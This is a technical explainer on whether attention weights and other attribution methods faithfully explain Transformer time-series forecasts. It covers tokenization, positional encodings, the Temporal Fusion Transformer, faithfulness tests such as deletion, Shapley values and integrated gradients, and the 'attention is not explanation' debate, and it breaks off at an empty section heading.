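# Attributing Transformer Forecasts to Past Time Steps: Attention Weights, Positional Encodings and Pooling

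## How a Transformer forecaster works and what attribution asks of it

A Transformer forecaster is a neural network that takes a stretch of past data and predicts what comes next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. The network is built around attention, an operation that lets every part of the input draw directly on every other part. Transformers have since been used to forecast electricity demand, road traffic, shop sales and financial volatility. An attribution is a set of scores measuring how much each element of the input contributed to one particular prediction.

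*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that forecasts the hourly electricity consumption of 370 customers for the next 24 hours from the past 168 hours (one week). If the forecast for tomorrow at 6 p.m. is unusually high, the hours that produced it could be yesterday evening, the same weekday a week ago, or a single freak reading on Thursday night. A grid operator would treat the forecast differently in each case.

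An attention layer gives every past hour a weight. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so a plot of them over time, called an attention map, can look like a division of credit for the forecast, with, for example, 30% going to yesterday evening and 12% to last Tuesday. Vaswani and colleagues remarked that, as a side benefit, attention "could yield more interpretable models". Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether the weights explain anything, and the argument is hard to follow without knowing what the weights multiply and what happens to the result afterwards.

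The question has also become more practical because the models now forecast well. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports a July 2026 snapshot of GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks on which lower scores are better. Repeating last season's value scores 1.000, the simple linear model DLinear scores 0.846, and Chronos-2, a pretrained Transformer not fitted to the target series, scores 0.485.

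### From readings to tokens

A Transformer divides its input into tokens. In text, these are words or pieces of words. Chen and Wang point out that there is no canonical choice of token for a series of numbers. The choice determines what an attention weight can refer to.

The earliest time-series Transformers made each time step a token. A week of hourly data then gives 168 tokens. A learned map, the embedding, turns each one into a vector of $d$ numbers, and an attention weight refers to an hour. (The original Chronos also went step by step, but it first sorted the scaled readings into a fixed set of bins and treated each bin as a word.)

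PatchTST, the model that Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, proposed, uses patches of consecutive steps instead. Each patch covers $P = 16$ steps and a new one starts every $S = 8$ steps. The model pads the end of the series with copies of the last value, so a window of length $L$ yields

$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{L-P}{S} \right\rfloor + 2$$

tokens. A window of 336 steps becomes 42 tokens, and our week would become 21. The main attraction is cost, since attention compares every token with every other: on a road-traffic dataset, patching cut training time from 10,040 seconds to 464. The forecasts improved too. But most hours now sit inside two patches, and a weight on a patch leaves open which of its 16 hours mattered.

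iTransformer goes further and makes the whole history of each variable a single token. With demand, temperature and price as inputs there are three tokens, and the attention map is a three-by-three table of variables against variables. Time has vanished from the map. The model still uses the order of the readings, but it does so in the embedding and in the feed-forward layer described below, where no attention weight records it.

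### Positions

Attention on its own is permutation-equivariant, meaning that shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Only the readings themselves would distinguish last night from last Monday, so a positional encoding is used to add each token's position in the sequence.

The original Transformer adds a fixed vector of sines and cosines to each token. At position $pos$, the entries numbered $2i$ and $2i+1$ are

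$$\sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right),$$

so that some entries swing quickly from one token to the next and others hardly move over thousands of steps. This is the sinusoidal encoding. A learned encoding is also a vector added to each token, but training fits its entries, one vector per position. Vaswani and colleagues tried both and found nearly identical translation quality. PatchTST uses the learned kind.

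With either encoding, the vector that enters the first attention layer is the sum of one vector for the reading's value and one for when it was taken. Two other families of encodings leave the tokens unchanged and act inside attention, so they are easier to understand after the attention formula.

### The attention formula

Put the token vectors into a matrix $X$, one row per token. Then

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V, \qquad Q = XW_Q,\quad K = XW_K,\quad V = XW_V .$$

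The network learns the three matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ in training, and they stay fixed afterwards. They give every token a query, a key and a value vector, which are the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $QK^{\top}$ is the dot product of the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$, and it is large if the two vectors point the same way. Dot products tend to grow with $d_k$, the number of entries in a query or key. Dividing them by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops them from growing so large that nearly all the weight lands on one token, which would stall training. The softmax then exponentiates each entry and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so the resulting attention weights are non-negative and each row sums to one. Multiplying these weights by $V$ replaces each token with a weighted average of value vectors.

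Attention weights alone don't show how much each past hour contributes to the output, because the contribution also depends on the value vectors. Suppose one query attends to three past hours with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors are the single numbers 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0, the products are 0.07, 0.49 and −0.09. The second hour supplies nearly all of the output, even though it gets only a quarter of the attention and the first hour gets two thirds.

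Chen and Wang make the same point in general form by comparing attention with a vector autoregression, the standard linear model of econometrics. There, each past step has its own coefficients, which may be positive or negative and are the same for every window of data. In a forecaster with a single attention head, the step $i$ hours back contributes

$$a_i \, D \, v(y_{t-i}),$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight, $v(y_{t-i})$ the value vector and $D$ the matrix that maps to the forecast. The network recomputes $a_i$ for each window. It can never be negative, so whether an hour pushed the forecast up or down depends entirely on the other two factors, and the attention map shows neither.

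The remaining positional encodings change the attention scores. A relative bias adds a term that depends only on the gap between two tokens. ALiBi, one example in Irani and Metsis's (2025) survey *Positional Encoding in Transformer-Based Time Series Models*, subtracts the distance multiplied by a slope. With eight attention heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256. A token 24 hours away therefore loses 12 points of score in the steepest head, which leaves it almost no weight, and under 0.1 in the shallowest. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so their dot product depends on the content of the two tokens and the gap between them. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) replaced PatchTST's learned encoding with a rotary one, partly to keep position out of the vectors passed to later layers.

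### After attention

Real models run several attention heads in parallel, each with its own $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, then concatenate their outputs and multiply them by another learned matrix. They also stack layers. The original Transformer's encoder had six layers with eight heads each. Given 168 hourly tokens, it would produce 48 attention maps of 28,224 weights each, so presenting a single attention map means selecting one or averaging several.

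Each attention step has a residual connection around it: the layer adds its output to the vector that came in, then rescales the sum. A token's old content therefore travels onward whatever weight attention gave it. Next comes a feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each token separately,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2 ,$$

with its own residual connection. It tends to be the bulkier part. *Deconstructing a Minimalist Transformer Architecture for Univariate Time Series Forecasting* (2025) works through the whole chain on 35 readings of search interest in the word "restaurant", using windows of seven readings and four numbers per token. Even in that toy, 48 weights form the queries, keys and values, while the feed-forward layer has 148 parameters.

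How much attention and the feed-forward layers each contribute depends on the tokens. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on the internal vectors before and after each component to find where properties such as a patch's volatility become easy to decode. In PatchTST, decoding improved 3.2 times as much across the feed-forward layer as across attention, averaged over eight datasets. In iTransformer, it improved more across attention. The same was true of PatchTST when they cut its tokens to single readings, though the total improvement was smaller. Linear probes can show that information is available but not that the forecast uses it, so I think a more telling result is that a PatchTST trained without attention performed within a few percent of the full model.

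Even a perfect account of such a model's attention weights would explain only a small part of how it produces a forecast.

After the last layer the network holds one final vector per token and needs 24 numbers. The output head does the conversion, and designs differ in what they keep:

- A last-state head reads only the final vector of the most recent token.
- A class token is an extra token with no data of its own. It gathers information from the others through attention, and the head reads only its final vector.
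- Mean pooling averages all the final vectors into one.
- Attention pooling also averages them, but with weights that the network learns.
- A flatten head joins all the final vectors end to end and gives each position its own weights. PatchTST has one. With 21 patches and 128 numbers per token, it would need 64,512 weights to produce 24 hours.

Some forecasters fit none of these. CATS, one of the models Kim and Kim examined, has a learned query for each future patch and uses it to gather information from the past.

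### Three questions about one forecast

Someone who asks why the demand forecast for 6 p.m. tomorrow is so high may want to know which past time steps received the most attention weight, which inputs changed the forecast, or what caused the demand. An attention map shows only the first, but readers can easily mistake it for an answer to the other two.

"Where the model looked" is a figure of speech for the attention weights, which by definition give how much weight one head in one layer puts on each position.

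Attribution in the proper sense is about what changed the model's output. It means working out whether the forecast would have moved if last Tuesday's reading had been different, and if so, in which direction and by how much. The toy calculation above shows that a large weight can go with a small effect. An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computed.

Even a faithful attribution does not establish what caused the demand. Suppose a faulty meter recorded zero on Thursday night. That reading may well lower the forecast, and a good attribution should flag it, although it had no effect on how much electricity anybody used. An attribution can also miss a real cause. If a heatwave raises demand but the model has no temperature data, the attribution goes to yesterday's high readings because they are the only trace of the heat in the input.

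Econometricians have separate tools for such questions. An impulse response shows how a shock spreads through a system over time, and estimating it requires assumptions that identify the shock. One series Granger-causes another if its history improves the forecast of the other, given everything else on record. Chen and Wang state that attention weights are neither impulse responses nor measures of Granger causality, and that even a genuine Granger relationship should not be interpreted as the effect of an intervention.

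### Many outputs instead of one label

Much of the work on explaining time-series models concerns classification, where the model assigns a whole recording to a category. *A Systematic Review for Transformer-based Long-term Series Forecasting* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from forecasting, which predicts real values. The tests in Irani and Metsis's survey are classification tasks. In one of their datasets, each brain-wave recording has 178 time steps, and the task is to assign it to one of five sleep stages. Because each recording gets one label, attribution needs only one list of scores showing how much each time step mattered to that label.

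A forecaster has many outputs to explain. The electricity model of Lim and colleagues returns a median and the 10th and 90th percentiles for each of 24 hours, or 72 numbers in all. Scoring each of the 168 past hours for each output gives 12,096 scores for one customer on one day. Users can ask for fewer scores by choosing a target, such as the 6 p.m. figure, the daily total or the timing of the peak, but a past hour may matter for one target and be irrelevant to another. Forecasts also have units, so a useful attribution would give the number of kilowatt-hours that, for example, Tuesday evening added or Thursday night subtracted, compared with some reference.

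The demand forecaster in *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (Akamatsu and Yamanaka, 2026) shows how easily attention weights can be mistaken for explanations of particular outputs. It turns 168 past hours into an image, which an image Transformer condenses into a class token. The class token then supplies a single query over 24 further tokens, one for each hour of the coming day, and a head produces all 24 forecasts. The highest of the 24 resulting attention weights need not mark the hour where the model places the peak, because the tokens contain weather and calendar data but no demand, and the same weights serve every output. Nothing in the design ties the weight on 6 p.m. specifically to the forecast for 6 p.m.

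### The Temporal Fusion Transformer

The Temporal Fusion Transformer, which Lim and colleagues first released in 2019, made attention a selling point for interpretable forecasting. They objected that popular methods for explaining a finished model from outside, such as LIME and SHAP, ignore the time order of the inputs in their usual form. They therefore built the explanation into the network.

At each time step, a variable-selection network assigns softmax weights to the input variables and computes their weighted sum. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the steps in order, then runs over the past and the coming day, replacing a positional encoding. Lim and colleagues follow it with a single attention layer to keep the model explainable. Each future hour has its own row of attention weights and its own final vector, from which linear maps produce the three percentiles. This is an advantage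 over a pooled design because the attention weights for 6 p.m. differ from those for 3 a.m. However, the low and high estimates for 6 p.m. share one row of weights, so the row cannot show why the range between them is wide.

The attention layer itself has an unusual feature. In a standard layer, two heads may give the same hour a weight of 0.3 and multiply it by quite different value vectors, one raising the forecast and the other lowering it. Averaging the two weights would then mean little. Lim and colleagues make all the heads share one value matrix $W_V$ and average their weights:

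$$\tilde{H} = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} A_m\right) V\, W_V ,$$

where $A_m$ is the weight matrix of head $m$, $M$ is the number of heads and $V$ here stands for the token vectors before the value projection. There is now one averaged map acting on one set of value vectors, and the map is meant to show which time steps the forecast draws on.

Sharing removes the conflict between heads, but the value vectors for different hours can still vary in size and direction, as in the toy example. The LSTM also carries information from earlier hours into each position before attention begins, so a weight on Tuesday at 6 p.m. also reflects some of Tuesday afternoon. In addition, a gated bypass lets information skip the whole attention block.

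Lim and colleagues average the trained model's attention weights over the test data. For electricity and traffic, the averages spike at daily intervals. For retail sales, they show a weaker weekly pattern and are larger for the last few days. The averages for stock-market volatility are flat, but the attention pattern for the S&P 500 departs sharply from its average around the 2008 financial crisis. Lim and colleagues also examine the model's variable-selection weights, which are meant to rank the inputs.

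These patterns match what a person would expect, and Lim and colleagues suggest using them as a sanity check. They also tested how accuracy changed when they replaced the attention weights with a fixed matrix, the same for every input, and, separately, when they replaced the LSTM with a standard positional encoding. These two changes hurt performance most, raising the loss on the 90th-percentile forecast by more than 6% on average. This is decent evidence that weights that adapt to the input improve the forecasts, but it does not show whether the hours where attention spikes were the ones that moved a given forecast.

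For electricity, the median variable-selection weight among the past inputs is 0.462 for the hour of the day and 0.359 for power usage itself. These weights are not exact shares of influence, because each variable passes through its own small network before the weighting. Still, they suggest that the daily spikes in attention could come from matching hours, regardless of the demand at those hours. The token for 6 p.m. tomorrow contains the same hour as the tokens for 6 p.m. on earlier days.

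## What makes an attribution faithful, and how faithfulness is tested

An attribution is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. The daily spikes in the Temporal Fusion Transformer's attention are plausible because they look right to people who know how electricity demand behaves, but they may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the two properties need separate tests and that many researchers had confused them.

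### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a second network trained on human-written justifications to justify a model's decisions. It learns to produce convincing text, but nothing in its training ties that text to the model. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn attributions for hospital patients into prose. They warn that the language model has enough medical knowledge to write a fluent explanation from any source.

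A faithful attribution can seem implausible. Suppose a faulty meter recorded zero at 3 a.m. on Thursday, and a model relies heavily on that reading when it forecasts demand for Saturday evening. If the forecast is low, a faithful attribution would give that reading most of the credit. A grid operator might dismiss this because a reading from two days earlier should hardly matter, but the attribution would lead them to the faulty meter.

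Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need one. They also argue that an explanation can help users without being faithful, and imagine a heat map that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because they would distrust predictions with odd-looking maps, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg want the same tests applied to models with built-in explanations, which would include the Temporal Fusion Transformer.

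Yeo and colleagues measured plausibility and faithfulness separately on intensive-care models. For plausibility, they checked whether high scores fell on readings that count as serious on a standard severity scale. For faithfulness, they removed the high-scoring readings and measured how much the prediction changed. On two of their five networks, WinIT was the most plausible method tested but scored only 0.030 and 0.032 for faithfulness. Integrated gradients, explained below, was less plausible but more faithful, scoring 0.051 and 0.067.

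Faithfulness is probably a matter of degree. An attribution reduces the network's entire computation to, say, 168 numbers, so it loses information and will mislead on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect every method to fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for some region of inputs. For example, a method might be dependable for ordinary weekdays but poor for public holidays.

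### Scores that add up and have the right sign

Completeness, also called conservation, requires the scores $\phi_i$ to add up to the prediction minus the prediction for a baseline input $\bar{x}$:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(\bar{x}).$$

If the baseline is an average week, the scores are in kilowatt-hours and add up to the difference between tomorrow's forecast and the forecast the model would make after an average week. Attention weights always sum to one, regardless of the forecast, so they are not complete in this sense.

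Integrated gradients achieves completeness with calculus. It moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to the actual readings, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the distance each reading moved:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

By the chain rule, these terms sum to the rate at which the forecast changes along the line, so their integrals add up to the total change.

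Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Start from the baseline and switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, noting how much each switch changes the forecast. Then average over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[f\big(x_{B_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}}\big) - f\big(x_{B_i(\pi)}\big)\Big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $B_i(\pi)$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in order $\pi$, and $x_B$ has actual values for the inputs in $B$ and baseline values elsewhere. Within any order the changes add up to the full difference, so the averages do too. With 168 hours there are too many orders to try, so software samples some at random.

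A toy forecaster predicts the higher of two past readings, yesterday's (3 kWh) and last week's (1 kWh). Its forecast is 3 kWh, and with a baseline of zero for both readings, the difference to explain is also 3 kWh. The table also includes the plain gradient and leave-one-out, which resets one input to its baseline and records the change in the forecast.

| Method | Yesterday | Last week | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
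| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete, but they give different attributions here. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), where yesterday's reading is always the higher one, so last week's reading gets nothing. Shapley values also count the order in which last week's reading is added first and raises the forecast by 1, so it gets some credit. Completeness doesn't show which method is better, because even a method that gave all 3 kWh to a randomly chosen hour would satisfy it.

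A score should also be positive if the input raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the input with the largest score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the score implied. On two text datasets and one of questions about images, raw attention weights, which are never negative, failed in 28% to 40% of cases. Multiplying each weight by its gradient cut the failures to between 2% and 6%. Standard removal metrics barely detected the problem, probably because they combine the effects of many inputs, so one wrong sign at the top has little effect on the result.

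### Deleting inputs and putting them back

A deletion test progressively replaces inputs, starting with the highest-scored, and records the output. The deletion curve plots this output against the share of inputs replaced, and a good attribution should produce a large early change. An insertion curve starts from the baseline input and restores the highest-scored inputs first, which should quickly bring back the original forecast.

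The result of a faithfulness test on a forecaster can depend on whether the test measures the change in the forecast or the change in its error. Removing a faulty reading, for example, may well make the forecast more accurate. A test based on error would then give a lower score to an attribution that correctly marked that reading as influential.

Passing the test shows that replacing the chosen hours with those particular values changes the output more than replacing other hours does. The ranking among the chosen hours could still be wrong, and the replacement itself may have caused the change. For example, setting the top 17 hours of a week to zero creates a series of blackouts that was absent from the training data. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, repeat a warning from earlier work that accuracy may then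 drop because the input is unusual, even if the deleted readings were unimportant. That earlier work proposed retraining the model after each deletion, but this tests a different network from the one that made the forecast.

Other researchers use more than one way to remove an input. Liu and colleagues averaged the results of deleting tokens, setting their attention weights to zero, and replacing them with a neutral token. Yeo and colleagues tried deleting a reading, replacing it with the variable's median, and replacing it with the patient's nearest reading in time. They preferred the nearest reading because it is the most realistic. But replacing the 6 p.m. demand with the 5 p.m. demand, for example, retains most of the information, so an hour the model relies on can look irrelevant.

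Even the units of a deletion score can mislead. AOPCR, a common summary for time-series classifiers, averages the drop over the deletion steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPCR} = \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{m=0}^{M}\Big[f(x) - f\big(x^{(m)}\big)\Big],$$

where $f$ is the raw score of the predicted class before its conversion to a probability, and $x^{(m)}$ is the series after $m$ deletion steps. In October 2026, Rehman and Mondal (2026), in *SEA-Net*, reported training the same classifier under two recipes, one with at most 400 passes through the data and one with 1,500. Its AOPCR rose from 2.457 to 12.060, a factor of 4.9.

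Rehman and Mondal used synthetic data, so they knew which time steps contained the signal. While AOPCR rose fivefold, a measure of how well the ranking matched those steps, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.681 to 0.643. They attribute the rise in AOPCR to scale, because longer training makes the raw class scores larger. Multiplying every class score by five would also multiply AOPCR by five, without changing the predicted class or the ranking of time steps.

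They attribute the difference to the training budget alone, but the shorter recipe also used early stopping and label smoothing, a technique that discourages extreme class scores. The experiment therefore cannot isolate the effect of longer training. Whatever caused the difference, the problem with the scale remains. Forecasts at least have fixed units, but a factory that uses a hundred times as much power as a household will also tend to have larger deletion scores, so the scores need rescaling before they can be compared.

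### Agreement between methods

Researchers also check whether an attribution agrees with gradients or with leave-one-out. Agreement shows that the two methods rank the inputs similarly. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) relays an objection from Neely and colleagues that this check assumes one of the methods is nearly right. They found little correlation among a range of attribution methods, so it is unclear which one should be the standard.

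The toy forecaster shows how the check can go wrong. If both readings are 3, leave-one-out gives each a score of zero, because removing either one leaves the forecast at 3. Shapley values give each 1.5. The check would count this disagreement against the Shapley values, even though the forecast came from those two readings. Two methods could also agree perfectly and both be wrong if they both overlook duplicated information.

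A more basic check is to scramble the network's weights and see whether the attribution changes. Chaszczewicz describes experiments on image classifiers in which only two of the tested methods fully passed both this check and a similar one that trains the network on random labels. Several methods produced sensible-looking maps for networks that had learned nothing useful. Passing shows only that a method doesn't ignore the model, which is a minimal requirement for faithfulness.

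### Data with known answers

The remaining approach is to build data where the location of the signal is known. Ismail and colleagues did this for classification in 2020. Each sample had 50 variables over 50 time steps, filled with noise from one of seven random processes. Inside a chosen region, they typically added 1 to the readings for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They made 70 such datasets, trained recurrent networks, convolutional networks and Transformers on them, and reported results only for models with over 95% accuracy. Because they knew the noise process, they could replace deleted readings with fresh draws from it, which largely avoids the problem of unnatural inputs.

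Most of the ten attribution methods found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every variable at those steps. For a convolutional network on one dataset, the plain gradient scored 0.331 on a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is best. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored 0.294, even though deleting its top inputs reduced accuracy slightly faster. The methods with the steepest accuracy drops usually had the lowest precision and recall. One likely reason is that Ismail and colleagues deleted inputs making up a fixed share of the total score in each round, so they deleted more inputs for methods that spread their scores over many inputs.

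They proposed a two-stage correction that first scores each time step by masking the whole step and measuring how much the attribution map changes. It then scores the variables within the high-scoring steps and multiplies the two scores. Applied to the plain gradient, the correction raised the result from 0.331 to 0.399 but took much more computation. *WinTSR* (2024) later developed the idea for newer models and tested it on regression as well as classification.

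The 2020 results are less discouraging if the goal is only to find which past time steps mattered. The methods mostly found them, and maps for single-variable series were accurate. But the known answer marks where the data contain a signal, and the network may not use all of it. In some of these datasets, more than 35% of the 2,500 readings were informative, and a network could classify perfectly from a fraction of them. A faithful attribution would leave out the informative readings the network ignores and score lower as a result. Chaszczewicz notes that success on synthetic data may not carry over to real data.

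### Why time series are harder

Neighbouring time steps carry much of the same information. If demand at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. is nearly identical, the network can rely on either, and deleting one may barely change the forecast. Scoring the whole evening as a block avoids this problem but gives a coarser attribution.

A demand series also has no value that means "absent". A word can be dropped from a sentence, but replacing an hour's demand with zero simulates a blackout, and replacing the 3 a.m. reading with the weekly average simulates an unusually busy night. Deleting the hour shifts the readings before or after it to a different time of day. Every attribution is therefore relative to the reading chosen as a replacement. In the toy forecaster, raising the baseline from 0 to 2 for both readings changes their Shapley values from 2.5 and 0.5 to 1 and 0.

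Finally, a time step can influence the forecast indirectly, through a later step. A heatwave on Monday raises demand that day, and buildings that stay warm raise it again on Tuesday. Even if the network uses only Tuesday's demand, Monday's heat still affects the forecast through Tuesday's demand. The designer of an attribution method has to decide whether Monday gets any credit.

### The argument against flat scores

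*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (preprint, July 2026) argues that Monday should get none and that standard methods get this wrong. It covers global explanations, which average scores over many windows to describe a model's general behaviour. It draws an arrow from a past reading to a forecast if the forecast still depends on that reading once all the other readings are fixed. These arrows form a directed acyclic graph (DAG), and an explanation is "DAG-faithful" if its scores, cut off at some threshold, imply the same dependencies as the graph.

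A faithful attribution must meet two conditions. It must give the readings the same scores for any two models that agree on every input the data can produce, and it must give a reading a score of zero if the forecast does not depend on that reading given the others. The preprint calls a method "flat" if it scores each reading from its gradient or without conditioning on the other readings, and argues that no flat method can meet both conditions.

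The proofs use two past readings. In a version with simple numbers, let $x_2 = 0.5x_1 + \text{noise}$, with both readings averaging zero, and compare the forecasters $f_1 = x_2$ and $f_2 = x_2 - x_1$. Suppose a method scores $x_1$ by how far the expected forecast shifts when only $x_1$ is known. The shift is $0.5x_1$ for $f_1$ and $-0.5x_1$ for $f_2$. These are equal in size, so $x_1$ gets the same score in both, although $f_1$ does not use it.

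Without the noise, $x_2 = 0.5x_1$ exactly, and $f_3 = x_2 + (x_2 - 0.5x_1)$ makes the same forecasts as $f_1$ on all real data because the term in brackets is zero. But the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is −0.5 for $f_3$ and zero for $f_1$.

The preprint also tests existing methods on forecasters of these three types. The table gives some of the scores for $x_1$. KernelSHAP and ShapTime are based on Shapley values. WinIT replaces readings with draws from a learned model of the data, and Dynamask learns which readings it can blur without changing the output.

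| Method | $f_1$ (should be 0) | $f_2$ (should be above 0) | $f_3$ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Several premises look weak. One is a theorem that Shapley values credit $x_1$ under $f_1$ whether or not the method accounts for correlations when it fills in missing readings. KernelSHAP's score of 0.00 contradicts this. Changing $x_1$ alone cannot affect a forecast that depends only on $x_2$. The theorem does hold for Shapley values that infer a missing $x_2$ from $x_1$, because knowing $x_1$ then shifts the expected forecast.

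Whether $f_1$ and $f_3$ should get the same scores is also debatable. If a faulty meter broke the link between the two readings, $f_3$ would respond to $x_1$ and $f_1$ would not. Someone who wants to know what the network computes should probably prefer the gradient scores. Jacovi and Goldberg list a similar premise among the assumptions behind existing tests, namely that models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. They take no position on whether it is sound.

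The $f_3$ example also shows a problem with the definition of an arrow. When $x_2$ is exactly half of $x_1$, fixing either reading fixes the other. Once one reading is given, the forecast does not depend on the other, so by the preprint's definition there should be no arrows, though the preprint draws one from $x_2$. Both readings would have to score zero even though the forecast varies with them, which violates completeness. Real hourly demand is not perfectly correlated, but neighbouring hours can come close.

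It is also unclear whether using a single number per reading causes the problem. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* first attributes the problem to how methods compute their scores and later to the format itself. Dynamask also gives one number per reading and passes all three cases, but its pass on $f_2$ depends on a score of 0.01, and the preprint fails another method for scoring 0.01 on $f_1$. Every arrow in the graph runs from a past reading to a forecast, so a separate list of scores for each forecast could represent the whole graph.

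The argument therefore shows only that, when readings are correlated, the way a method fills in missing values can decide whether a reading gets credit, not that flat scores cannot be faithful. For example, ShapTime credits a reading that $f_1$ ignores, and WinIT misses one that $f_2$ uses. Both functions are two-input formulas written by hand, so the size of such errors in a trained forecaster remains an open question.

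## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

Researchers had been explaining predictions with attention weights for several years before anyone tested whether the weights were faithful. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran a large set of tests on text models and concluded that they were not. The argument runs:

1. If attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each input mattered.
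2. A different set of weights is a different explanation, so it should come with a different prediction.
3. In common text models, the weights agree only weakly with other measures, and very different weights often give the same prediction.
4. So attention weights are not faithful explanations.

Premises 1 and 2 set a standard, and premise 3 reports experiments. Most of the dispute has been about the standard.

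The models were mainly bidirectional LSTMs, which read a text forwards and backwards and produce one hidden state $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer averages the hidden states with weights $\alpha_t$, and a linear layer with coefficients $\theta$ turns the average into a prediction. For a two-way classification,

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t)\Big),$$

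where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. The second form shows that each position supplies a single number, $\theta\cdot h_t$, and that attention only averages these numbers.

Jain and Wallace trained such models on seven binary classification datasets, whose texts range from single sentences from film reviews to hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words. They also used two sources of question-answering tasks and a dataset where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

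### Agreement with other measures

They tested premise 1 by comparing the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The table gives some of the averages. The last column is for a simpler encoder that replaces the LSTM and processes each word on its own, so $h_t$ contains no information about other words.

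| Texts | LSTM: attention and gradient | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Simple encoder: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (positive) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts (hockey) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Discharge summaries (diabetes) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A $\tau$ of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient order roughly 69% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement is much higher with the simple encoder, which suggests that the LSTM causes much of the disagreement. Any LSTM hidden state may already contain information from the whole text when attention is applied, so the weight at the position of "waste" may reflect other words too.

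Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found this part of the work convincing in *Attention is not not Explanation*, the best-known reply. Others rejected the premise that attention should agree with established attribution methods. A review of the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), cites Neely and colleagues' finding that these methods barely agree with one another. On that view, attention's disagreement with them is not grounds for rejecting it as an explanation.

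Jain and Wallace have a partial answer, because gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by about 0.2 to 0.25 on average. They also admit that neither measure is ground truth and that nobody knows how high the correlation should be. Another objection is that $\tau$ counts every pair of words, including hundreds of irrelevant words whose order is mostly noise. They reply that this noise should have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out just as much, which seems fair.

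Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, avoided the noise by looking only at the most influential word. They masked each word in turn to find the one the model relied on most, then counted how many words a reader would have to check, going from highest attention to lowest, before reaching it. On one of their tasks, ordinary attention in an LSTM did not focus on the words the model relied on, so the weak agreement isn't just an artefact of $\tau$. It can be avoided, though, because attention became faithful when they trained it to match words that human annotators had marked, and the model's performance improved by 4 to 8 points.

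### Different weights, same prediction

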